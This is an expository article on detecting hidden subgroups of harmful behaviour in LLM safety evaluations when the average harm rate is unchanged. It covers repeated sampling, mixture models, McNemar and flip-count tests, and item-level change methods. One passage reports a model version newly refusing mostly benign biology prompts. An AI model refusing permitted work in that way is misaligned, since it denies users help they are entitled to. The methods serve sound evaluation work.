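# Detecting subpopulations of model behaviour hidden by unchanged average scores

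## What can an unchanged average harm rate hide?

A safety evaluation of a language model consists of a set of test prompts and a rule for deciding whether the model's answers are harmful. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these evaluations before a model's release, after updates, and when the software around it changes. The result is usually a single figure, the share of answers that were harmful, and people mostly want to know whether it rose or fell. Sometimes the figure stays the same because some prompts have become much more likely to produce harmful answers while others have become less likely to, and the changes cancel out. In the 1930s, statisticians argued about a version of this problem in randomized experiments.

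An *item* is one test prompt or scenario, and a *response* is one output that the model produces for it. The distinction matters because a language model draws each next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same item can produce a refusal on one run and usable instructions on the next. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats a response as one realization of a random variable, which is too little by itself to characterize a model. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fully remove this variation, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI systems.

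A *condition* is a setting under which an evaluator runs the items, such as a model version, a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the user's message) or a scaffold (the program that lets a model use tools and work in several steps). A safety comparison usually runs the same items under two conditions. The *judge* is the person or model that labels each response harmful or safe. Large evaluations mostly use another language model with written grading criteria, and the guide advises checking a sample of its labels against human ones. Judges make mistakes, but the problem described here would exist even with a perfect judge.

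Two rates follow from these definitions. The *item harm rate* is the probability that a response to one given item, under one condition, is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the same quantity under the name query-risk. The *mean harm rate* is the average of the item harm rates. With *N* items, and $p_i$ for the harm rate of item *i*,

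$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

An evaluator can only estimate $p_i$ from the share of sampled responses that are harmful. With one response per item, that share is either 0 or 1, whatever the underlying rate.

### Two hundred items under three conditions

Take an evaluation with 200 items. Suppose that items 1 to 20 ask for help with phishing emails, items 21 to 40 concern self-harm, and the rest cover other subjects. The evaluator runs all of them under three conditions, whose true item harm rates are these:

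| Condition | Items 1–20 | Items 21–40 | Items 41–200 | Mean harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The average for B is (20 × 0.91 + 180 × 0.01) / 200, or 20 / 200. C has the same average, but its high rates are on different items. If the evaluator samples one response per item, each of the three conditions produces 20 harmful responses on average.

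Under A, the model fails occasionally on every item. Under B, it is nearly reliable on 180 items but provides almost no protection on the 20 phishing items. Under C, the phishing problem is gone, but there is an equally bad problem with self-harm items. The phishing items in B form a *subgroup*, a set of items (or responses) where the model's behaviour differs from the rest. These items share a subject, but a subgroup doesn't need a common subject or a label assigned in advance.

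The *mixing distribution* is the share of items at each harm rate, regardless of which items they are. In A, all items have a rate of 0.10. B and C have the same mixing distribution, with 10% of items at 0.91 and 90% at 0.01.

A and B also differ in the source of their variance. A single yes-or-no label with mean 0.10 has variance 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, part of which comes from differences between items and the rest from inconsistency within an item. The between-item part is zero in A and 0.0729, or 81% of the total, in B. The mean alone determines the total, so the total is the same in both cases, and one response per item cannot distinguish A from B. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this kind of split in a capability benchmark. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, but on one of them the results varied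 more between questions and less within each question. Real safety evaluations show such patterns too.

If the average harm rate is unchanged, either no item's harm rate changed, or some rose and others fell by the same total. From A to B, 20 items rise by 0.81 each and 180 fall by 0.09 each, so the rises and the falls each total 16.2. More patterns are possible when the mean changes. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) lists three item-level patterns that would each fit a gain of two percentage points in a benchmark score: every item improves slightly, a minority improves a lot while the rest stay the same, or some items improve and others deteriorate, with more total improvement than deterioration.

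### Who meets the average

A developer who expects traffic to resemble the test set can still use the mean harm rate to estimate the total number of harmful responses. If users spread a million requests evenly over the 200 items, about 100,000 responses will be harmful under A, B or C.

But users don't send requests spread evenly over the items. A teenager who keeps asking about self-harm sends requests like items 21 to 40, where the harm rate is 0.01 under B and 0.91 under C. Cacioli similarly argues that someone who picks a new model version for its higher overall capability score may get worse results in their own field, and can't tell this from the overall score.

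Attackers make the problem worse because they can choose their items. An attacker who tries items at random until one yields a harmful response needs ten attempts on average under each of the three conditions. The successful prompt then works again 10% of the time under A, but about 83% of the time under B, where it probably belongs to the subgroup. Under B, it is therefore worth saving and sharing.

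Angell and colleagues write the corresponding risk for a deployment. If *n* queries come independently from some distribution, the probability that at least one of them has an item harm rate above a threshold τ is

$$1 - P(p_i \le \tau)^n .$$

If τ is 0.5 and 20 queries are drawn at random from the test items, the chance of at least one such query is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, under B or C. Under A, the chance is zero for any number of queries.

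B is not worse than A in every respect. An attacker who sends each of the 200 prompts ten times can expect at least one harmful response on about 130 of them under A and about 37 under B. A is therefore worse if the danger is a single leaked answer on any of many subjects, while B is worse if the danger is reliable help with one subject. The mean harm rate doesn't show which of these dangers an organization faces. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm, treats worst-case failures as the driver of harm. That seems right for an attacker who keeps using one prompt, but too strong as a general rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends matching the statistic to the purpose, with means for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own", though it wrote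 that guidance mainly for capability tests.

### Three meanings of "no difference"

A statistical test tries to reject a *null hypothesis*, a precise statement that there is no difference. For two conditions run on the same items, "no difference" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before:

- Equal means: the average of the item harm rates is the same under both conditions.
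- Equal mixing distributions: for every rate *t*, the same number of items have a harm rate of *t* or less under both conditions.
- No item changed: every item has the same harm rate under both conditions.

If no item changed, the mixing distributions are equal, and if the mixing distributions are equal, so are the means. The implications do not run the other way, and the running example shows both gaps:

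| Null hypothesis | A against B | B against C | A against a second run of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means | true | true | true |
| Equal mixing distributions | false | true | true |
| No item changed | false | false | true |

An evaluator who suspects that averages hide differences might draw a histogram of item harm rates for each condition. The histograms would show that A and B differ, but those for B and C would be identical, so the difference between B and C is easy to overlook. Only an item-by-item comparison would show that 40 of the 200 items had moved almost from one end of the scale to the other.

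The strongest and weakest of these hypotheses closely resemble R. A. Fisher's *sharp* null and Jerzy Neyman's *weak* null, which statisticians have long distinguished. The sharp null is that the treatment affects no unit. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) writes it as $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for every unit *i*, where the two terms are the unit's outcomes with and without the treatment. The weak null is that the effect is zero on average, and *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) observes that researchers often want to test it. The sharp null needs a small adjustment for language models. A model's response is random even when nothing has changed, so the adjusted null is that each item's probability of harm stays the same, not its outcome.

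Neyman had this preference because he apparently saw less practical use in detecting effects on individual units when the average effect was zero, according to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015). This reasoning is sensible for someone choosing a fertilizer for a whole field, because only the total harvest matters. It transfers badly to safety evaluation, where gains on one group of items do not compensate the people harmed by losses on another.

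### What a p-value refers to

The observed average varies by chance even when the true average does not change. With one response per item, condition A yields between 16 and 24 harmful responses in about seven runs out of ten, so a reported rate of 8% in one run and 12% in the next would be unremarkable. A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. To find it with a *permutation test*, the analyst randomly reassigns the condition labels many times, recomputes the difference each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

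Shuffling the labels is valid only if they make no difference under the null hypothesis. When evaluators run the same items under both conditions, they can swap labels within each item, which is valid exactly when that item's harm rate is the same under both conditions. The null hypothesis is therefore that no item's harm rate changed, but the test can still miss changes in individual items. If evaluators use the difference in means as the test statistic, the test responds to differences in means, so it will rarely reject the null hypothesis when comparing A with B or B with C, no matter how many responses they collect.

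Strictly, a rejection refutes only the claim that no item changed, but the analyst may want to conclude that the means differ. For yes-or-no outcomes, that inference is often sound. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that a shuffling test on the difference in means keeps its error guarantee under the weak null (equal means, even if individual items changed) in several common designs, including matched pairs. This result helps justify reporting that the mean has moved, but not that it is unchanged.

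### Severity and the size of the subgroup

Everything so far has treated harm as yes or no, but many judges grade it. *HarmProfile* (2026), for instance, uses an automated grader, StrongREJECT, that scores each response from 0 to 1, and the judges in *SHARP* give severity scores alongside yes-or-no labels. To turn graded scores into a harm rate, an evaluator has to pick a cut-off. Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75 on a five-step version of the StrongREJECT scale, so responses at 0.75 and 1.0 count equally, and one at 0.5 counts as safe.

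Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful under both an old and a new condition, but the old condition produces 90 mild harms and 10 grave ones, while the new one produces 50 of each. The mean harm rate is 10% both times. Garcia-Lorite and Merino distinguish the probability of an undesirable outcome, which is what the harm rate measures, from the expected loss, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by its loss. If a mild harm has a loss of 1 and a grave harm a loss of 10 (the ratio is a judgement), the total loss rises from 190 to 550. All three null hypotheses can still hold, because every item may keep the same harm rate while its harmful responses get worse. The expected loss is also an average, so it too can hide a change in the mix of harms. For example, 190 mild harms and no grave ones would also give a total loss of 190.

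A subgroup can also grow while its own harm rate falls. For example, an update to condition B could change 20 items at 0.91 and 180 at 0.01 into 40 items at 0.46 and 160 at 0.01. With one response per item, the expected number of harmful responses would still be 20 (18.4 + 1.6). If the enlarged subgroup consists of the phishing items and the self-harm items, the update has roughly halved the harm rate on phishing but raised it from 0.01 to 0.46 on self-harm. A developer who had trained the model specifically to refuse phishing requests would see an average of 10% both before and after, and might well conclude that the training had done nothing.

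## How many responses per item does it take to see a subgroup?

With one response per item, condition A (every item has a 0.10 probability of a harmful response) looks the same as condition B (a tenth of the items have a probability of 0.91 and the rest 0.01). If the items are drawn at random from a large pool and the evaluator ignores their content, each response independently has a 10% chance of being labelled harmful under either condition. A million items would give a very precise estimate of the mean harm rate but no way to tell A from B.

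Subject labels can help. Sorting the 20 harmful responses under B by subject shows that about 18 came from phishing prompts. But this only works if the subgroup matches a label that someone thought to attach, whereas repeated sampling doesn't depend on labels.

### From one response to two

If an item has harm rate *p* and the evaluator samples it twice, both responses are harmful with probability *p*². Averaged over the items, that gives

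$$\text{A: } 0.10^2 = 0.01, \qquad \text{B: } 0.1\times 0.91^2 + 0.9\times 0.01^2 \approx 0.083 .$$

Among 200 items, the evaluator should therefore see about 2 items with two harmful responses under A and about 17 under B. The total is the same, 40 harmful responses out of 400, but 36 items fail once under A and only about 7 do under B, where the rest of the harm comes from items that fail both times. Under A, 8 or more items fail both times in roughly one in a thousand evaluations, so a single run of B is enough to rule A out.

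### Moments, and how many groups the data can separate

The *j*-th *moment* of the mixing distribution is the average of the *j*-th powers of the item harm rates. The first moment is the mean harm rate, and the second is the average of the squared rates. The *j*-th moment is also the probability that *j* responses to a randomly chosen item are all harmful.

With *k* responses per item, the evaluator can learn only the first *k* moments of the mixing distribution, however many items there are. This is because the probability of any particular count of harmful responses out of *k* is a weighted sum of powers of *p* no higher than the *k*-th, so two mixing distributions with the same first *k* moments produce the same distribution of counts. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace this result to the statistician Henry Teicher.

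Two responses per item show that B has a spread, but they don't determine its shape. The three mixes below have the same first two moments. The numbers are expected counts out of 200 items.

| Mix of item harm rates | Two responses: both harmful | Three responses: all harmful | Three responses: exactly two harmful | Three responses: exactly one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at 0.91, the rest at 0.01 (B) | 16.6 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
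| 12.1% at 0.829, the rest at 0 | 16.6 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 8.3% at 1.00, the rest at 0.019 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 | 10.1 |

The differences between these mixes matter for safety. In one, the model never fails outside the subgroup, and in another, it fails every time inside the subgroup. A third response per item begins to distinguish the mixes.

The number of responses needed per item depends on the number of groups. Two groups have three unknowns: the share of items in one group, and a harm rate for each. Two responses per item can yield 0, 1 or 2 harmful ones, but the three frequencies add up to 1, so only two carry separate information, too few to determine three unknowns. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018) gives the general rule. A mixture of *G* groups has 2*G* − 1 unknowns and *k* responses supply *k* separate frequencies, so *k* must be at least 2*G*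 − 1. Teicher proved in the early 1960s that this number is also sufficient. Two groups therefore need three responses per item, three groups need five, and four need seven.

More items can't make up for too few responses per item. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter simulated two groups with rates of 0.269 and 0.818 and divided 500 trials among items in two ways. The estimates clustered around the true rates with 100 items and five trials each, but with 250 items and two trials each, they spread along a curve of rate pairs that fit the data equally well.

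Teicher's condition assumes unlimited items, though, so it doesn't tell us how many a real evaluation needs. *Algebraic and Analytic Approaches for Parameter Learning in Mixture Models* (Krishnamurthy, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for equal-sized groups whose rates are multiples of some step ε. The number of items that suffices for exact recovery grows like (*k*/ε)^(8/√ε), and with a step of 0.01 the exponent is 80. This is an upper bound, so fewer items may be enough, and groups as far apart as those in B are much easier to separate. But an evaluator shouldn't expect the minimum number of responses per item to be enough to separate several groups with similar rates.

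Another option is to plot each item's observed share of harmful responses without counting groups. Ye and Bickel show that, with plenty of items, the average gap between this plot and the true mixing distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*k*. At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many responses per item.

### Extra variance and the beta-binomial model

Analysts often avoid the limit on moments by assuming a shape for the mixing distribution, commonly a *beta distribution*. This distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, which determine whether its curve is a single hump, a slope, or a U with most of its weight near 0 and 1. If item harm rates follow a beta distribution, the number of harmful responses per item follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. Its only unknowns are α and β, so two responses per item are enough to fit it.

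The parameters are easier to read in another form. The mean harm rate is *m* = α/(α + β), and the correlation between two responses to the same item is *r* = 1/(α + β + 1). This correlation equals the share of the total variance that lies between items, so *r* is 0 in A and 0.81 in B. If *X* is the number of harmful responses an item gives out of *k*, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = k\,m(1-m)\,[\,1+(k-1)\,r\,].$$

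The variance of the count for an item is *k m*(1 − *m*)[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], where *r* is the correlation between any two of its *k* labels. With ten responses per item, the variance is 0.9 in A and about 7.5 in B. An evaluator can compare the variance of the counts across items with *k m*(1 − *m*); a clear excess means that the items differ. With one response per item, the variance is *m*(1 − *m*) whatever *r* is.

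The variance formula holds for any mixing distribution, beta or not, so it is a safe way to detect a spread. Describing the spread with a fitted beta is riskier, because a beta can have two peaks only at 0 and 1. Suppose half the items have a harm rate of 0.2 and half have 0.6. The beta with the same mean and variance has α = 2 and β = 3, with a single peak at 0.33, a rate that no item has.

Even in B, where the groups do lie near the extremes, the fit is off. The fitted curve is a U that puts about 15 of 200 items between 0.1 and 0.9, where B has none, and about 13 above 0.9, where B has 20. The fit would look perfect with two responses per item, but the mismatch shows up with ten, where the fitted model predicts about eight items with three to seven harmful responses and B produces about one.

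The assumed shape also affects what an evaluator concludes about a single item. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own beta distribution as a starting belief and updates it with the observed counts. If the starting belief treats all harm rates as equally likely, five safe responses out of five still leave a 53% probability that the item's harm rate is above 0.10. If the starting belief is the U-shaped curve fitted to B, the same responses leave a probability of about 1%. The first figure is too pessimistic for most safety evaluations, where most items have harm rates close to 0, and the second is reliable only if the fitted curve is accurate.

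### How much refusals vary in practice

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt *flipped* if a model's 20 responses to it received more than one label. Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of prompts flipped, with an average of 24.9%.

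Part of that figure comes from counting partial compliance as a separate category. The average drops to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. The 20 responses also mix four conditions, one for each temperature. At temperature 0, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped across the five seeds, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Inconsistent judging also caused some flips. For Qwen 2.5, one of the four models, 154 prompts produced five identical responses at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts.

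Larsen then estimated how many responses an evaluator needs, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge. For each prompt, Larsen drew a smaller sample from the 20 responses and checked whether its majority label matched the majority label of all 20. The labels matched for 92.5% of prompts with one response, 95.1% with three, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

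Those recommendations are for getting the majority label right, not for seeing a subgroup. The majority label for an item with a harm rate of 0.30 is "safe", and a sample that yields this label hides the 30% of responses that are harmful. In the running example, one response matches an item's more likely label 90% of the time under A and 98% of the time under B, so B looks more reliable even though it contains the dangerous subgroup. Flip rates are misleading in the same way, since about 88% of items flip over 20 responses under A and about 25% under B. They also depend on the number of repeats (B's flip rate would be 8% with five), so flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats aren't comparable.

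All of Larsen's models are small. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for fallacious arguments, sampled five responses from a larger model, GPT-5.5, for each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt. The model refused none of the five in 44.1% of combinations, all five in 48.4%, and some but not all in only 7.5%. The average refusal rate is around one half, but almost none of the combinations have a rate near that. If every combination had a rate of one half, about 3% would have no refusals and about 3% would have five. Five responses per combination are plenty to see two peaks this far apart.

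### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator who can collect 600 responses might run 600 items once, 200 items three times, or 60 items ten times. If the items are drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error of the estimated mean (its typical distance from the true value) is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*)[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/600. When no spread exists, an estimate of *r* from all pairs of responses to the same item has the standard error shown in the last column below.

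| Items × responses | Standard error of the mean, A | Standard error of the mean, B | Subgroup items expected in B | Standard error of *r* if items don't differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 60 | no estimate possible |
| 200 × 3 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | 20 | 0.04 |
| 60 × 10 | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 6 | 0.02 |

For estimating the mean alone, new items are at least as useful as repeats. Pooling the responses as if they were independent would give 1.2 points in every row, which is wrong for B in two of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives similar advice for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Items accounted for 80% of the variance there, so the paper recommends adding items first and rewording the prompt only when the items run out.

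Whether 200 items with 3 responses each (200 × 3) or 60 items with 10 each (60 × 10) is better for detecting spread depends on what the evaluator expects. Both detect B easily. A milder spread, with half the items at 0.03 and half at 0.17, has an *r* of about 0.05. That is nearly three standard errors with 60 × 10 but little more than one with 200 × 3, where it could easily be mistaken for chance. But 60 items is a small sample for measuring a subgroup's size. If 10% of the pool belongs to the subgroup, the sample might well contain as few as three such items or as many as ten. For a first look at a model with suspected sharp failures, 200 × 3 seems the better compromise.

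If the evaluator cares only about the 200 items at hand, not a larger pool, differences between items add no uncertainty, because every item is in the sample. Three responses per item then give a standard error of 1.2 points under A but 0.5 under B, where the model behaves the same way every time on most items.

Repeating only some of the items can be enough. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) spread a budget of 1,100 runs over 880 coding tasks by running each task once and a random 220 a second time. They then use the number of pairs that disagree to bound the error of the overall score. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower confidence intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations. In a safety evaluation, 220 such pairs would also reveal a spread, because about 40 would disagree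 under A (18%) and about 8 under B (3.4%). But two responses per item can't show whether the spread consists of two groups or something else.

Finding the individual items that can fail takes far more responses than estimating the mean. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on two small models, first with 5 responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% in both runs, but the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Some of the additional prompts are probably false alarms, because a human rater agreed with only 81% of the judge's "unsafe" labels in a check on 200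 responses, and one wrong label among 150 responses is enough to count a prompt as failing. Even so, five responses per prompt missed many prompts that can fail. The gap grows when harms are too rare to appear in an ordinary number of responses. Angell and colleagues needed 10,000 responses per query to find that Llama-3.1-8B could answer 74% of their queries harmfully, compared with the 1.6% they had found with one response per query.

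Repeating every prompt that many times takes a lot of compute, so several methods concentrate responses where they are most useful. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the short run and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of that ranking contained 25.4% of the failures that the long run later found. Choosing prompts that resembled known failures did nearly as well. Kher and colleagues repeatedly pick the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts pass a threshold. This saved more than 40% of the responses on two agent benchmarks but helped little on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, because the model treated nearly all of them alike. The method in Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops sampling once estimates are precise or stable enough, and it saved 57% to 97% of the planned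 trials in a 200-item evaluation with ten repeats. The overall conclusions matched those of the full run, which supports stopping early when measuring the mean but doesn't show that a small subgroup would still be detected.

A simple two-stage version needs no special software. Under B, sampling three responses to each of 200 items yields about 25 items with at least one harmful response, 20 of them from the subgroup. Ten more responses to each of those 25 items, 250 in total, separate the items that nearly always fail from those that failed by chance. The evaluator should estimate these items' harm rates from the new responses only, because the items were selected for having a harmful response among the first three, and including those three would overstate the rates.

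## How can one tell whether individual items changed?

In the running example, conditions B and C differ only in which items are dangerous. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a *paired comparison*, which means running the same items under both conditions and comparing the results item by item. An item *flips* if its label changes between the two runs, either from safe to harmful or from harmful to safe. Most research on flips uses capability benchmarks, where the labels are correct and incorrect.

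### What McNemar's test compares

With one response per item under each condition, every item falls into one of four cells of a flip table. These are the expected counts in the running example:

| Comparison | Harmful both times | Safe, then harmful | Harmful, then safe | Safe both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 160.4 |
| A, then A again | 2.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 162.0 |
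| B, then B again | 16.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 176.6 |

Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the two middle columns matter for deciding whether two paired rates differ. Items with the same label both times add equally to both totals. If *b* items flip towards harm and *c* items flip away from it, the mean harm rate changes by (*b* − *c*)/*N*, and McNemar's statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the means are equal, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction, so the analyst can treat the flips as fair coin tosses and compute an exact p-value. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version that tests only for deterioration, which makes it more sensitive to small losses of accuracy.

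The test works well when most of the flips go in the same direction. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared three versions of Claude Opus on 141 prompts about biological research, with five trials per prompt. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, the majority answer changed from compliance to refusal on 23 prompts and from refusal to compliance on none. If both directions were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about once in four million comparisons. Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were on benign prompts.

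Between B and C, the expected number of flips is equal in both directions, so the test detects no change. It rejects even less often here than when A is compared with itself, which gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Items 21 to 40 nearly always flip towards harm and items 1 to 20 nearly always flip away from it, so the two counts stay close together. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6, but the test rejects only when the difference reaches about 12.

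Kübler and colleagues also use McNemar's logic to recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, since those items cost money and contribute nothing to the test. In ten runs of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 5,604 questions never changed label. But those questions supplied 356 of the 2,472 flips when the team switched to a 4-bit version of the model. Dropping such items may be worth the saving when tracking average accuracy, but it would be a mistake in a safety evaluation, where it matters if an item that has never failed starts to fail.

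### Comparing flips with a noise floor

Adding up the flips in both directions avoids the cancellation, but the total is hard to interpret by itself because items also flip between two runs of the same condition. An item with harm rate *p* in the first run and *q* in the second flips with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Between B and C, 40 items flip with probability 0.902 and 160 with probability 0.0198, for about 39 flips. Two runs of the same condition give, as before, 36 flips (18% of items) under A and about 7 (3.4%) under B.

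So a drastic change can produce about as many flips (39) as no change at all (36). The evaluator needs to know the *noise floor*, the number of flips that appear when the same condition runs twice. B and C each have a noise floor of about 7, so 39 flips between them is far too many to be due to chance.

The two conditions can have different noise floors, and then it matters which one the evaluator uses. Going from A to B produces 36 flips on average, exactly the noise floor of A, although 20 items have become much more dangerous. The right comparison is with the average of the two floors, here about 21, because

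$$\text{expected flips between conditions} - \text{average noise floor} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-q_i)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is zero only if no item's harm rate changed. It is 14.6 for A and B and 32.4 for B and C. An evaluator should therefore run each condition twice and compute the excess. To get a p-value, the evaluator can shuffle the condition labels among each item's four responses many times, recomputing the excess each time. This tests the strictest null hypothesis, that no item changed, with only 800 responses.

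Researchers studying language models started by counting the answers that changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compressed models, mainly ones that had undergone *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Six quantization schemes changed average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because wrong answers changed more often than right ones, which made up for the changed wrong answers that landed on another wrong option. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers to MMLU questions changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones, and a third or more of the changed wrong answers could be expected to land on the right option.

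Dutta and colleagues didn't report how often answers flip when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. At temperature zero, repeating the run flipped 1.3% of the answers, and changes of hardware or serving software that should make no difference in theory flipped up to 2.8%. An 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% without losing accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that any rule treating 5% flips as degradation would raise a false alarm here. They are right about average accuracy, but 8.7% is about three times the highest rate they measured without changing the model, so the answers to individual questions did change more than they would have in a rerun.

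Rewording a prompt can have the same effect. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used one model to improve the prompts of another. With the revised prompt, GPT-4o-mini improved on 8 of 49 legal questions and got worse on 9, so it got one fewer right overall. Without reruns, it isn't clear how many of those 17 flips the new prompt caused. They also cite a 2024 finding, closer to safety, that updates to models behind commercial interfaces made 10.9% of individual toxicity judgements worse.

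At temperature zero, a plain rerun can underestimate the noise. The model always picks the most likely next token (a word or word fragment), so two runs may be identical even if a tiny disturbance would have tipped a near-tie the other way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, encountered this in a safety evaluation of three small chat models, which received harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. In a check on two of the models, regenerating 100 replies from the same weights gave identical text every time, so the measured noise floor was zero. Yet 8-bit copies of the three models, which assign nearly the same probabilities to reference text, changed the harm label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The harm rate moved by at most 1.2 points, well within chance. Kaya therefore used the 8-bit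 copies as the noise floor for judging 4-bit ones.

The 4-bit copies changed roughly twice as many labels as the 8-bit copies. Llama 3.2 3B's harm rate didn't change, so its flips in each direction cancelled out. Kaya treats the number of flips only as context, which seems right with a single reply per prompt. The extra flips might come from one group of prompts becoming more dangerous while another became safer, or from a larger disturbance randomly changing the labels of more borderline prompts. Sampling each prompt repeatedly would distinguish the two explanations, because under the first, the same prompts would keep failing.

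### Finding the items that changed

An excess of flips shows that some items changed but not which ones. Cacioli borrowed a method for this from clinical psychology, the *reliable change index*, which therapists use to judge whether one patient's improvement is larger than measurement error could explain. Applied to two versions of a language model, it works as follows:

1. Sample ten responses per item from each version and record the share that is correct.
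2. Split each item's ten responses at random into two halves, many times, and measure how closely the halves agree across items. After a correction for the halves being shorter than the full set, this gives the reliability *r* of each version's scores.
3. Compute each version's measurement error as the standard deviation of its item scores times √(1 − *r*), and combine the two versions' errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.
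4. Divide each item's change by the combined error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, count the item as reliably improved or reliably worse.

Cacioli applied this to 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and two updates, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Llama's rose by 1.6 points, but the paper gives inconsistent counts of the questions that changed. Its percentages for the whole benchmark imply about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, while its comparison with chance uses 321 and 270. Both updates raised accuracy on many questions and lowered it on many others, but these results don't cover safety.

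The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these items, because the method sets one threshold per pair of versions, not one per item. For Llama the threshold was 0.167, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as a reliable change. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would differ by at least that much in about 50% of comparisons. The threshold is low because many questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, which lowers the average measurement error. The Qwen result is more convincing because the changes are larger. Half of the changed items moved by 0.90 or more, a difference that would almost never occur by chance with ten responses per version.

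Cacioli also ran a permutation test on the counts. Qwen's 254 deteriorations fell below the test's chance threshold of 299, but that doesn't mean they were noise. The thresholds match what one gets by swapping an item's two sets of ten responses as whole blocks, since half of Qwen's 560 changed items is 280 and chance adds about 19. If the test worked this way, every shuffle had the same number of changed items and only their direction varied. The test could then show that improvements outnumbered deteriorations, but not that either exceeded noise. Shuffling individual responses within each item avoids this problem.

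Testing every item also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 200 unchanged items can produce up to ten on average. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which makes any false alarm unlikely but misses many real changes. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The analyst sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *r*/*N*, and flags the first *r* items.

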